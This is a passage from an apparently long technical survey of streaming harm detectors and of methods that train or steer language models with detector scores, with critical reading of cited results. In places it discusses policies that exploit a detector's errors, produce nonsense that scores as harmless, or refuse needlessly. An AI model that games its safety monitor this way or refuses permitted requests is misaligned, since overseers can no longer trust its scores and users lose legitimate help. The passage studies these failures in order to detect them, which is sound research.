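When it read prefixes, the largest classifier still caught 98.4% of harmful replies, but it wrongly flagged 36.8% of benign ones, compared with 6.7% when it read complete replies. The benign replies in the dataset average about 216 words, so the classifier had a couple of hundred chances to raise a false alarm on each. It also treated each fragment as a finished text and had not been trained on unfinished harmless replies. A reply counted as harmful only after ten prefixes had scored above 0.9, so each wrongly flagged reply had at least ten wrong scores.

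The monitor of the same size wrongly flagged 2.3% of benign replies. It did better than the 7-billion-parameter classifier that read complete replies, but that is weak evidence in its favor, because the classifier also did worse than its two smaller versions and its training may have gone badly.

Rerunning an ordinary detector as a text grows is also slow. A detector that rereads a 512-token reply after every 32 tokens processes 4,352 tokens in total, and one that rereads it after every token processes 131,328. A network that reads from left to right and stores its earlier results processes 512.

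### Where token labels come from

The Streaming Content Monitor reads from left to right and has two output layers. One scores every token, and the other scores the whole reply from the vector at the last token. Training combines three losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{token}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{text}} + \eta L_{\text{logic}}, \qquad L_{\text{logic}} = -\ln(1 - c + c\,m)$$

The first two are ordinary classification losses, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ set the balance. In the third, $c$ is the score for the whole reply and $m$ is the highest score of any token. If $c$ is 0.9 and $m$ is 0.2, this loss is 1.27. If $m$ rises to 0.95, it falls to 0.05. The network therefore learns to flag at least one token in any reply it scores as harmful. When $c$ is 0, this loss is also 0, so only the token labels keep the network from flagging words in benign replies.

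After training, Li and colleagues kept only the token scores. The largest monitor stops a reply once four tokens have scored at least 0.7. On average, it needed only the first 18% of a harmful reply. Stopping at the first flagged token would catch about 99% of harmful replies with a precision of 84%, while waiting for ten would catch 91% with a precision of 98%.

The token labels came from FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and replies that Li and colleagues assembled for this purpose. They first tried two other ways of labelling words:

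- They compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its uncensored counterpart gave each token, and marked tokens where these differed by at least 0.5.
- They asked GPT-4o-mini to make a harmful reply harmless by deleting words, and marked the deleted words.

They inspected the results by hand and found neither method acceptable. Instead, they had a language model label each sentence, then marked every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences. A monitor with 1.5 billion weights reached a macro F1 of 97.9 with these labels, compared with 89.9 and 92.8 for the two earlier methods. But these scores measure how well the monitor classifies whole replies, so they don't show that the labels pick out the right words.

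FineHarm's word labels are in effect sentence labels with the function words left out. In "Open the victim's email account", the words "open", "victim", "email" and "account" would all count as harmful. A word's label depends on how its sentence ends, but when the monitor reads "Open", the rest of the sentence does not exist yet, so the monitor has to predict it. FineHarm therefore mixes judging a word with predicting the text that follows it.

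FineHarm also leaves out many difficult cases. Li and colleagues kept a benign reply only if all its sentences were benign too, and this check appears to have removed about 45% of the benign replies. Many of the removed replies probably mentioned something offensive in order to reject it. The test set comes from the same filtered collection, which helps explain the monitor's high scores on it.

Qwen used continuations to label the training data for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the variant of its guard model that judges each token. For each reply labelled "unsafe" or "controversial", it had several language models continue every prefix, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard judged the results. A prefix passed this first test if at least 85% of its continuations were unsafe or controversial. However, models may write harmful text after a harmful prompt whatever the first few words of the reply are, so Qwen also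 asked Qwen3-235B to judge the prefix without guessing how it would continue. Qwen then found the first token at which the prefix ending there passed both tests. It labelled all earlier tokens safe and gave that token and everything after it the label of the whole reply.

The opening about building a bomb would probably pass the first test but fail the second. Qwen's labels therefore indicate whether a text is already harmful, and the forecast serves only as a filter.

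Human annotators often disagreed about the exact token at which a reply became harmful. To test the timing of its detector, Qwen3Guard-Stream, Qwen asked them to mark the first harmful sentence instead, and dropped the replies on which they disagreed. In nearly 86% of the remaining 813 replies, the first token the detector flagged was in the marked sentence. But Kavumba and colleagues note that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the replies, so a detector that flagged the first sentence of every reply would have scored higher.

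StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of these replies by the end of the marked sentence, and Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size flagged 89.9%. All 813 replies are harmful, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. On a separate set of benign replies that resemble harmful ones, the two detectors had almost the same false-positive rate, 4.5% and 4.6%. On these tests, forecasting caught slightly more harmful replies without noticeably more false alarms.

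False alarms remain a common complaint about streaming detectors. *FreoStream* (2026) describes them as prone to blocking sensitive but harmless text. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes a detector that runs only at the end of each sentence, because one that runs after every token often has only an incomplete thought to judge. It is trained first on complete replies, then on replies cut off after each sentence.

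### Detection without token labels

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that token labels are unnecessary, because a guard model that can judge a complete reply must already have picked up signs of harm as it read. They look for those signs with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the vector at each token as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

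Their method needs only texts with a safe or unsafe label. For each text, it records the highest activation that each feature reaches at any token. It then ranks feature $j$ by

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of these activations over a group of texts and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A feature that averages 3.0 in unsafe texts and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.25, gets a score of 2. Fang and colleagues typically keep the 32 best features. The risk at a token is the sum of their activations there, each multiplied by its $s_j$, and the program stops the reply when the risk passes a threshold.

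Fang and colleagues call the method training-free because it can reuse published autoencoders, although they describe training one on Qwen3Guard-8B for their experiments. The table gives some of their F1 scores for harmful replies.

| Detector | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis2.0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
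| Qwen3Guard, 8B, complete replies | 63.2 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 77.7 |
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

NExT-Guard's lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF, where it scores 25 points higher than the guard model whose vectors it uses. It picked its features with labelled examples from the training portions of existing safety datasets, so it may have learned SafeRLHF's particular standard. On the other two datasets it does about as well as the detectors that use token labels, or slightly worse, which is still notable for a method that uses only text-level labels. The monitor's F1 score for harmful replies is far lower on all three datasets than the 97.2 it reached on FineHarm.

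Fang and colleagues also had people mark the harmful words in 300 replies where these were easy to locate. The monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop replies before the first marked word. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overreaction to single keywords, but some of the early stops could be correct predictions, since Li and colleagues designed their monitor to anticipate harm.

### When no single word is harmful

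"I know which school your daughter attends" can be a threat, although a neighbour could say it innocently. Replacing "school" or "daughter" might remove the threat, but neither word is harmful by itself. FineHarm's method would mark all the nouns and verbs. Qwen's would mark the token at which the threat becomes recognisable, perhaps "daughter" or "attends", although the words that made the sentence threatening may come earlier.

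Carelessness alone therefore can't explain why annotators disagree about tokens, because for some texts there is no right answer about which tokens are to blame. A forecast avoids this problem because it predicts the score of the finished text. The forecast might rise from 0.05 to 0.15 at "school", to 0.60 at "daughter" and to 0.80 at "attends", and each word would be assigned its share of the increase. These shares still depend on word order, as with any reward based on changes between prefixes.

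Dangerous instructions raise a similar difficulty. The first four steps of a recipe may be ordinary chemistry, and only the fifth, which a boundary detector flags, may reveal what the recipe is for. If the developer penalises only the flagged tokens, a training method that uses only each token's own score gives the policy no signal about the first four steps, even though they supplied most of the dangerous information. PPO can pass some of the penalty back to those steps.

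### Training on token scores

Li and colleagues tried their monitor as a source of training signals in a small experiment with DPO. They weighted each token of the rejected reply by the monitor's score $s_t$:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \sum_{t} s_t \ln \frac{p_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})}\right)$$

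If every $s_t$ is 1, this is ordinary DPO. When harmless words score near 0, training mostly lowers the probability of the words the monitor rates as harmful.

The weights also train the model to imitate the preferred reply. Suppose the monitor scores the earlier pair, "Your idea is bold" and "Your idea is vile", giving "vile" 0.95 and the other words 0.02. In ordinary DPO, the terms for the three shared words cancel. With the weights, the loss raises the probability of those words in the preferred reply with a weight of 1 and lowers it in the rejected reply with a weight of only 0.02. The weighted sum is no longer the reward that the derivation of DPO assumes, so the loss is best seen as a heuristic.

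Li and colleagues trained an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B on the PKU-SafeRLHF preference data. GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's replies to harmful prompts from 1 to 10, with higher scores for less harmful replies.

| Kind of harm | Before training | DPO | Token-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 5.29 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Pornography | 3.33 | 4.11 | 5.11 |
| Crime | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
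| Privacy | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Emotional harm | 2.30 | 2.60 | 7.20 |
| Physical harm | 3.90 | 5.70 | 3.90 |
| Insults | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.60 |
| Immoral acts | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.90 |

The plain average over the eight rows is 3.47 for DPO and 4.19 for the weighted version. Most of the difference comes from emotional harm, and without that row the averages are 3.60 and 3.76. Ordinary DPO did better on physical harm. The scores look like averages over only 9 to 14 prompts per row, since most of them end in a round tenth, so a few replies could change the results. Li and colleagues also set $\beta$ to 0.05 for the weighted version and 0.1 for ordinary DPO, which leaves the weighted version freer to move away from the reference model. Helpfulness was slightly lower with the weights, at 5.42 compared with 5.61. They call the experiment preliminary, and it gives only weak support for token weights.

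A larger experiment used token scores as rewards for PPO. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *TLCR*, began with pairs of preferred and rejected replies from a dataset on helpful and harmless dialogue. They asked GPT-4 to improve each rejected reply with as few edits as possible. Words that GPT-4 deleted or replaced became negative examples, the words it put in became positive ones, and unchanged words counted as neutral. A network based on Llama 2 then learned to predict the probability $D_t$ that a token is positive, with a target of 0.5 for neutral tokens. The reward for each token is

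$$r_t = 2D_t - 1$$

A token with a probability of 0.9 earns +0.8, and one with a probability of 0.3 earns −0.4.

Over three runs, the trained model averaged 5.04 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10. PPO with a full-text reward averaged 4.68, and a version with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 averaged 4.89. GPT-4 both supplied the edits and marked the test, which may favour the method. However, human raters agreed with the ranking, and preferred the trained model's reply 45% of the time when shown replies from four models. Yoon and colleagues trained an ordinary full-text reward model on GPT-4's edited replies, and PPO with that model scored only 4.21, so the edits alone don't explain the gain. The researchers did not measure harmfulness separately.

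When they removed the negative rewards, the policy wrote longer replies, which earned more positive rewards, and when they removed the positive rewards, it wrote shorter replies, which drew fewer penalties. A streaming harm detector gives only penalties, so adding up its token scores favours short replies, and the easiest short reply is a one-line refusal. Adding up sentence scores also favours short replies. Rewarding the change in a forecast avoids this bias.

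Developers seem to have rarely trained language models with streaming detectors so far, though the token-by-token detector in *Self-ReSET* is an exception. The 2026 detectors described here, including *FreoStream* and *SentGuard*, are for monitoring replies as a model writes them. For its own reinforcement learning, Qwen used the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete texts.

### Steering the model while it writes

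A detector that can score prefixes can also change what a language model writes without changing the model's weights. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) trains a left-to-right reward model, based on the smallest GPT-2, to predict a text's final score from every prefix. At each generation step, the method appends each of the most likely next tokens to the prefix, scores the results and adjusts the tokens' probabilities accordingly.

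In the soup example, the logits were 2 for "good", 1 for "cold" and 0 for "vile". If the predicted rewards are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, and the program adds five times each word's reward to its logit, the probability of "vile" falls from 9% to about 0.15%. "Good" rises from 67% to 78%, and "cold" falls slightly, from 24% to 22%.

This kind of steering aims at the same target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For a single token $v$, the earlier formula for the best policy under that objective works out to

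$$p^*(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{M(x, y_{<t}, v)}{M(x, y_{<t})}$$

where $M$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's continuations of a prefix. If the rewards of those continuations are close together, $M$ is roughly $e^{V/\beta}$, with $V$ as the average reward. Adding $V/\beta$ to each logit then gives approximately the best policy, and the factor of five above corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.2. The approximation is poor when a prefix can lead to very good and very bad texts. Steering also requires the reward model for every reply the system ever writes, while training requires it only once.

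Qwen tested a simpler intervention, a system called CARE, with its 4-billion-parameter streaming detector. CARE holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user. If the detector flags something, CARE deletes the held-back text and prompts the model to reflect and try again, up to five times. The table compares the percentage of safe replies under CARE with Qwen's results for training the same model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning with the hybrid reward.

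| Mode and method | Safe, WildGuard | Safe, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, unchanged | 64.7 | 47.5 |
| Direct, CARE | 95.7 | 85.7 |
| Direct, reinforcement learning | 98.1 | 86.5 |
| Thinking, unchanged | 59.0 | 43.8 |
| Thinking, CARE | 88.9 | 72.0 |
| Thinking, reinforcement learning | 97.4 | 83.4 |

In direct mode, CARE came close to reinforcement learning without training the language model. It did clearly worse in thinking mode, where the detector also performs worse. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens in direct mode and 101 in thinking mode. A judge model rated the quality of replies higher with CARE than without it, but Qwen did not report how often the model refused.

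## Letting gradients pass through the generated text

A detector whose weights are available can supply gradients as well as a score. In *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, Liu, Dong and colleagues contrast the single number that REINFORCE gets from each sample with the gradient from backpropagation, which gives the slope in every direction. The gradient stops at the random choice of a token, so a developer has to replace that choice with a smooth operation for the gradient to reach the language model.

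### Softening the choice of a token

A program can draw a token by adding a separate random number to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. If each random number is $g = -\ln(-\ln U)$, with $U$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, this picks every token with exactly its softmax probability. The numbers $g$ are called Gumbel noise. They don't depend on the model's weights, so the only obstacle left is the step that picks the highest total. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace that step with a softmax:

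$$\tilde y_v = \frac{e^{(z_v+g_v)/\tau}}{\sum_w e^{(z_w+g_w)/\tau}}$$

The result is a mixture in which each token $v$ has a share $\tilde y_v$ and the shares add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how even the mixture is. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the largest share approaches 1. The program averages the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their shares, and feeds this average to the detector. It also feeds the mixture back to the language model as the input for the next step. Every step from the language model's weights to the detector's score is then differentiable.

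In the soup example, the logits were 2 for "good", 1 for "cold" and 0 for "vile". Suppose the detector's toxicity score equals the share of "vile". The average toxicity of sampled words then rises with the logit of "vile" at a rate of 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.082. The table gives the slope from two draws of the noise, each at two temperatures. The sampled word is "cold" in both draws.

| Logits plus noise (good, cold, vile) | Temperature | Mixture (good, cold, vile) | Slope for "vile" |
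|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7, 1.9, 0.4 | 2 | 38%, 42%, 20% | 0.080 |
| 1.7, 1.9, 0.4 | 0.1 | 12%, 88%, almost 0% | 0.000003 |
| 1.0, 1.9, 1.85 | 2 | 24%, 38%, 37% | 0.117 |
| 1.0, 1.9, 1.85 | 0.1 | almost 0%, 62%, 38% | 2.35 |

At a temperature of 2, both draws give a usable slope, but the detector scores a blend of three words although the policy would have written "cold". At 0.1, the mixtures are closer to real words, but the slope is nearly zero unless "vile" is almost chosen, and then it is about 29 times too large. The average over many draws is close to correct but depends on rare, large values. Jang and colleagues recommend starting at a high temperature and lowering it to a small, nonzero value during training.

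The bias can be much larger with a real detector, which has been trained only on real words. Suppose a second detector returns the square of the share of "vile". It gives every real word the same score as the first detector, 0 or 1, but the slope in the first row of the table falls from 0.080 to 0.032. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that the true gradient depends only on the detector's scores for real texts, while the relaxed gradient also depends on its scores for inputs between them.

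### Real tokens forwards, soft tokens backwards

The straight-through version feeds the real token "cold", rather than the soft mixture, to the detector and to the next step of the language model. It then computes gradients as if it had used the mixture.

Liu and colleagues show that straight-through estimation is a first-order approximation. To estimate how the score would change if "vile" replaced "cold", the method extends the slope at "cold" in a straight line. The estimate is exact if the score is a linear function of the shares, as with the first detector above. With the second detector, the slope is 0 at "cold" and 2 at "vile". In the simplest version, which uses the plain softmax in the backward step, the estimate averages 0.09 × 2 × 0.082 = 0.015. This is less than a fifth of the correct 0.082, and drawing more samples doesn't bring the average closer. Liu and colleagues propose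 a correction called ReinMax, which averages the slopes at the two words and is exact for a squared score like this one.

Jang and colleagues found the plain relaxation slightly better than the straight-through version. Their losses were 59.0 and 59.7 when predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit, compared with 73.1 for REINFORCE. But the network made only 40 choices, each among ten options. A language model chooses from a far larger vocabulary at every position, and each choice affects all the later ones.

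### What the developer needs

The detector's weights must be available, and the detector must be able to take the policy's mixtures as input. The simplest way to meet the second requirement is to use the same vocabulary for both models, because the shares then apply directly to the detector's embeddings. *DTO* (2026), a method for rewriting stories, trains a text generator this way through a frozen scoring model. If the vocabularies differ, a developer could represent each of the policy's tokens by the average embedding of the detector tokens it splits into, but the detector would then receive inputs unlike any in its training data. Training a new detector on top of the policy's starting model is probably easier.

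Memory also limits relaxations. In reinforcement learning, the program can generate a text without storing intermediate results, then compute the gradient in one pass over the finished text. With a relaxation, the gradient has to pass back through the generation process one token at a time, so the program must store or recompute the results of every step. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, Zekri and Boullé (2025) raise the same concern about diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several rounds.

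### GRADE

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applied both versions to Qwen3-4B. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, so the results concern sentiment, not toxicity. The detector was a second copy of Qwen3-4B with frozen weights and a small classifier on top, trained on 5,000 labelled reviews. Each method made 250 updates, each using 16 continuations of up to 64 tokens. The reward runs from 0 to 1, and the last column gives a measure of how much the gradient varied.

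| Method | Test reward | Gradient variation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| Plain relaxation | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | not given |

To save memory, Nel kept only the 256 most likely tokens at each position and processed one text at a time. Training still took about two hours on a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with one hour for REINFORCE. The safety training described earlier used responses of up to 8,192 tokens, 128 times as long as Nel's texts.

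The baselines look poorly tuned. Nel used the same learning rate for every method and reports no search for better settings. Each run used only 4,000 texts, about as many as *Self-ReSET* used in four training steps. For PPO, Nel also set the discount to 0.99, so a reward at the end of 64 tokens has only about 53% of its weight at the first token. REINFORCE barely moved from the reference model, so its score of 0.617 is probably close to the untrained model's, which Nel does not report. If so, PPO made the model worse, which suggests a faulty set-up more than a weakness of policy gradients.

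The straight-through policy, by contrast, moved far from the reference model, reaching a KL divergence of 10 to 12. If six texts in ten are already acceptable, removing the badly scored ones should require a divergence of only about 0.5. The training objective subtracts 0.1 times the divergence from the reward. If the plotted divergence is the one in that objective, the penalty was 1.0 to 1.2, more than the largest possible reward. The straight-through policy would then have scored about −0.3 on the objective, and REINFORCE about 0.6.

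A policy that strays so far may have learned wording that this particular classifier happens to score well. Nel reports neither a second classifier nor a measure of fluency, so the results can't rule this out. The single-author preprint also covers only one task, with no repeated runs. Its significance tests compare rewards from different steps of the same runs, so they don't show that a new run would give the same ranking.

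### Does a relaxation lower the variance?

The table contradicts Nel's general proposition that, under mild conditions on the reward, the Gumbel-Softmax gradient never varies more than the REINFORCE gradient. The gradients of the plain relaxation, which is the version the proof sketch describes, varied more than 1,300 times as much as those of REINFORCE and sometimes exploded.

The three-word example also contradicts the proposition. With the average reward as its baseline, REINFORCE's gradient estimate for the logit of "vile" has a variance of 0.055. At a temperature of 2, the relaxed slope always lies between 0 and 0.125, so its variance is below 0.004. At a temperature of 0.1, the relaxed slope's variance is about 0.13, more than twice that of REINFORCE's estimate.

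Older work makes a more limited claim. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists lower variance as an advantage of differentiating through the sample, though the method is less general. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) also describes lower variance as the usual result, but adds that the variance is high when the function is rough, as often happens when small changes grow over many steps. According to *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (2024), the variance has an upper limit that depends on how steeply the function can change, but it is not guaranteed to be lower than REINFORCE's. Passing a mixture through a large network 64 times in a row can easily produce a steep function.

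The low figure for the straight-through version is also hard to interpret, because Nel calls the numbers standard deviations and does not divide them by the size of the gradient. Shrinking every gradient tenfold would shrink its standard deviation tenfold without making it any more reliable. Nel also planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps but stopped after 250, when it was still about 1.8. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the temperature in the backward step as typically small, because a small one gives low bias, though with high variance. Some of GRADE's smooth training may therefore have come from a high temperature that also biased its gradients.

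### Training a copy of a closed detector

A closed service supplies scores but no gradients. A developer can instead collect its scores for many texts and train an open classifier to predict them. This classifier can use the policy's vocabulary, which also lets it take the mixtures as input. The 5.9 million Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues published could be used to train such a classifier after Perspective shuts down.

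The copy may predict the scores well and still have misleading gradients, because its training data constrain its output only at the real texts they contain. The two detectors in the soup example show that classifiers can agree on every real text and still have different gradients. The copy's gradient might push the policy away from a word that the original service doesn't penalize.

Training also pushes the policy toward texts that the copy overrates. Suppose the service rates 1,000 texts as equally harmless, and the copy's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The text that the copy rates highest will be overrated by about 0.16 on average. Gradients make such texts easier to find because they show which changes raise the copy's score most. With the plain relaxation, the policy can also find mixtures of tokens that score well but don't correspond to any text.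 The straight-through version at least limits the policy to real tokens.

While the original service is still running, the developer can send it samples of the policy's latest texts and compare its scores with the copy's. If the copy's scores keep improving and the service's do not, the policy is exploiting the copy. The developer can then add the new texts to the training data and refit the copy. This requires many fewer calls to the service than reinforcement learning on the service's own scores, though that method avoids the copy's errors.

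### Following the gradient while writing

Developers can also use a classifier's gradient without training the language model. PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues published in 2019, uses the gradient during generation to steer the text towards a chosen attribute. This requires running backpropagation every time the model generates a text.

The idea has returned with newer detectors. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) illustrates the general procedure with a 2025 method by Pynadath and Zhang. The method starts with a draft and computes the gradient of the score with respect to every vocabulary token at each position. It samples tokens whose gradients suggest a better score, then uses their embeddings to adjust the logits as the model rewrites the text. For diffusion language models, *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model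 Alignment* (2026) feeds the reward model a blend of the soft and real embeddings, with a weight that can vary by position.

### Changing the weights at random

A developer can avoid differentiating the text, and even its log-probability, by experimenting on the weights. Evolution strategies do this in four steps:

1. The program makes $N$ copies of the model and adds a different set of small random numbers, $\sigma\varepsilon_n$, to the weights of each.
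2. Every copy writes responses to the same prompts, and the detector scores them.
3. The program normalises the copies' average rewards in the same way as GRPO, which gives each copy a value $Z_n$.
4. It moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size. If four copies get rewards of 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.85, their values of $Z_n$ are +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. The program adds a fraction of the first copy's random change to the weights and subtracts the same fraction of the second copy's.

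This method applies REINFORCE to randomly drawn weights instead of randomly drawn tokens. Each draw has weights $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, so the gradient of its log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $\varepsilon/\sigma$. The policy-gradient identity then gives $\mathbb{E}[R\,\varepsilon]/\sigma$ as the gradient of the average reward over nearby weights. This expression has no sum over tokens, so the method works with any full-text score without dividing credit among tokens. The difficulty is instead in determining which of the billions of weight changes helped.

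In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) successfully trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights using 30 copies of each model. This is surprising because, with 30 copies of a model with 7 billion weights, the cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient would be only about 0.00007, even if the rewards had no noise. They suggest that only a small number of directions in weight space may matter for fine-tuning.

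Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for PPO and 54.2% for the better of two GRPO runs. They also trained the same model to give shorter answers. With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies did not, even without a KL penalty. This is relevant to training on detectors, which often give meaningless text a good score, but it is one experiment with a different reward.

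In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reran the same code against another implementation of GRPO and got a different ranking. The table shows accuracy on Countdown for the two models that both groups tested. For Qiu and colleagues, it uses the better GRPO run.

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
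| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

Across four tasks and two models, Abdi and colleagues found that GRPO outperformed evolution strategies in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO's accuracy differs between their study and the original by 42 points for one model and 23 for the other, so the advantage first reported for evolution strategies may have come largely from a weak GRPO baseline.

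Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies damaged other abilities. As the Qwen model trained on Countdown, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell about 10% below its best level, while it stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that this movement causes the forgetting. They found that most of the weight changes have little effect and that a small set of larger ones accounts for the gains. With suitable settings, other abilities mostly survived. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting to small training sets, as Abdi and colleagues had trained on only 200 examples per task.

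Ba and colleagues also compared GRPO and evolution strategies using the same amount of computation. GRPO produced the larger gain in the share of single answers that were correct. Evolution strategies produced the larger gain in the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 16 or 32, because they kept the model's answers more varied. That second advantage matters less for toxicity, because a prompt fails the usual test if even one of 25 sampled texts is toxic, so the developer needs nearly every sample to be harmless.

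Using evolution strategies with a detector would raise another difficulty. Qiu and colleagues had each copy of the model choose the most likely token at every step, so that differences in reward came only from the weights. Text generated this way may be harmless even when one in 20 random samples is toxic, and the detector would then never score the toxic ones. Random sampling during training would let the detector score some of them, but it would bring back some of the noise that Qiu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

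Zeroth-order tuning is a closely related approach that can work with as few as two copies. The program adds a random change to the weights for one copy and subtracts it for the other, then moves the weights in proportion to the difference between their scores:

$$\hat g = \frac{R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon) - R(\theta-\sigma\varepsilon)}{2\sigma}\,\varepsilon$$

Malladi and colleagues brought this approach to language models in 2023 with MeZO. It needs far less memory than ordinary fine-tuning because it never runs backpropagation, but according to Qiu and colleagues its results were no better than those of other methods. Ba and colleagues found that comparing opposite changes gave no advantage on reasoning tasks, which they attribute to rewards that take only a few values. A detector that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has the same problem. If 1% of texts are toxic and each copy writes 16,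 there is a 72% chance that neither copy writes a toxic one, in which case the update is zero.

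## Checking the trained model and recognising failures

A policy's average score from the training detector can improve because the policy writes less toxic text, refuses more often, writes nonsense, or has learned what the detector misses. A developer needs other checks to tell these cases apart.

### The order of checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks and to run each one on the starting model too, since only the change matters.

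1. The developer scores new samples with the training detector, on prompts held back from training. If toxicity has not fallen, the training itself failed, perhaps because of a bad learning rate or too many uniform groups.
2. A second detector, built on different data, scores the same samples. A much smaller improvement suggests that the policy has learned to exploit the first detector's mistakes.
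3. People rate some of the texts, which reveals mistakes that both detectors share.
4. Perplexity and the share of distinct word pairs reveal gibberish and repetition.
5. Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects reveal needless refusals, such as those a guard-only reward encouraged in Qwen3-4B.
6. Tests of reading, mathematics or programming reveal lost abilities.
7. Prompts from another source reveal whether the policy improved only on the kind of prompt it trained on.

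Human raters need more than a random sample, because a well-trained policy produces few toxic texts. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) gave raters extra texts with high Perspective scores and weighted the ratings to correct for the oversampling. At least three people rated each of about 300 texts per model. The raters' agreement was only fair, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

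Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 continuations. Raters judge all 100 and call 30 toxic. They also judge 200 of the 9,900 unflagged texts and call one toxic, which suggests about 50 toxic texts among the unflagged ones. The estimated total is then about 80 toxic texts, most of which the detector missed. The estimate of 50 is very uncertain because it is based on a single toxic text, so rating more unflagged texts would improve the total most. A policy can learn to write harmful texts that detectors miss, and those texts would be among the unflagged ones.

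Fluency checks matter because broken text often passes as harmless. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) finds that when methods edit a model's weights directly, some of the apparent detoxification comes from degenerate text. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), switching off layers of Llama-3.2-3B raised perplexity from 12.96 to 135.37 on one dataset. Weakening the layers instead avoided this increase.

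A model can also lose ability while staying fluent. Welbl and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion weights on web pages, after removing every page with a toxicity score above 0.05. Raters found its text almost as grammatical and comprehensible as that of a model trained on all the pages. But its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, was 34.9%, compared with 50.1% for the model trained on all the pages.

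People should decide which prompts count as harmless for the refusal check, because guard models can be too strict. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 accepted only 57% of the harmless prompts in the paper's test set, while WildGuard accepted 92%. If Llama Guard 3 chose the prompts, the check would leave out many of those that the policy is most likely to refuse by mistake.

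### Why published toxicity figures seldom compare

Lu and colleagues report an average maximum toxicity of 0.527 for GPT-2 Large, while Wu and colleagues report 0.192. Both groups used RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective. The largest known difference between their methods is that Lu and colleagues took the most toxic of 25 continuations, and Wu and colleagues took the most toxic of four.

Suppose a share $p$ of continuations has a toxicity of $b$, and the rest have a lower toxicity of $a$. The highest score among $K$ continuations is $b$ unless all of them are harmless, so its expected value is

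$$a + (b-a)\big(1-(1-p)^K\big)$$

The table uses $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.8$ and $p = 4\%$.

| Continuations per prompt | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
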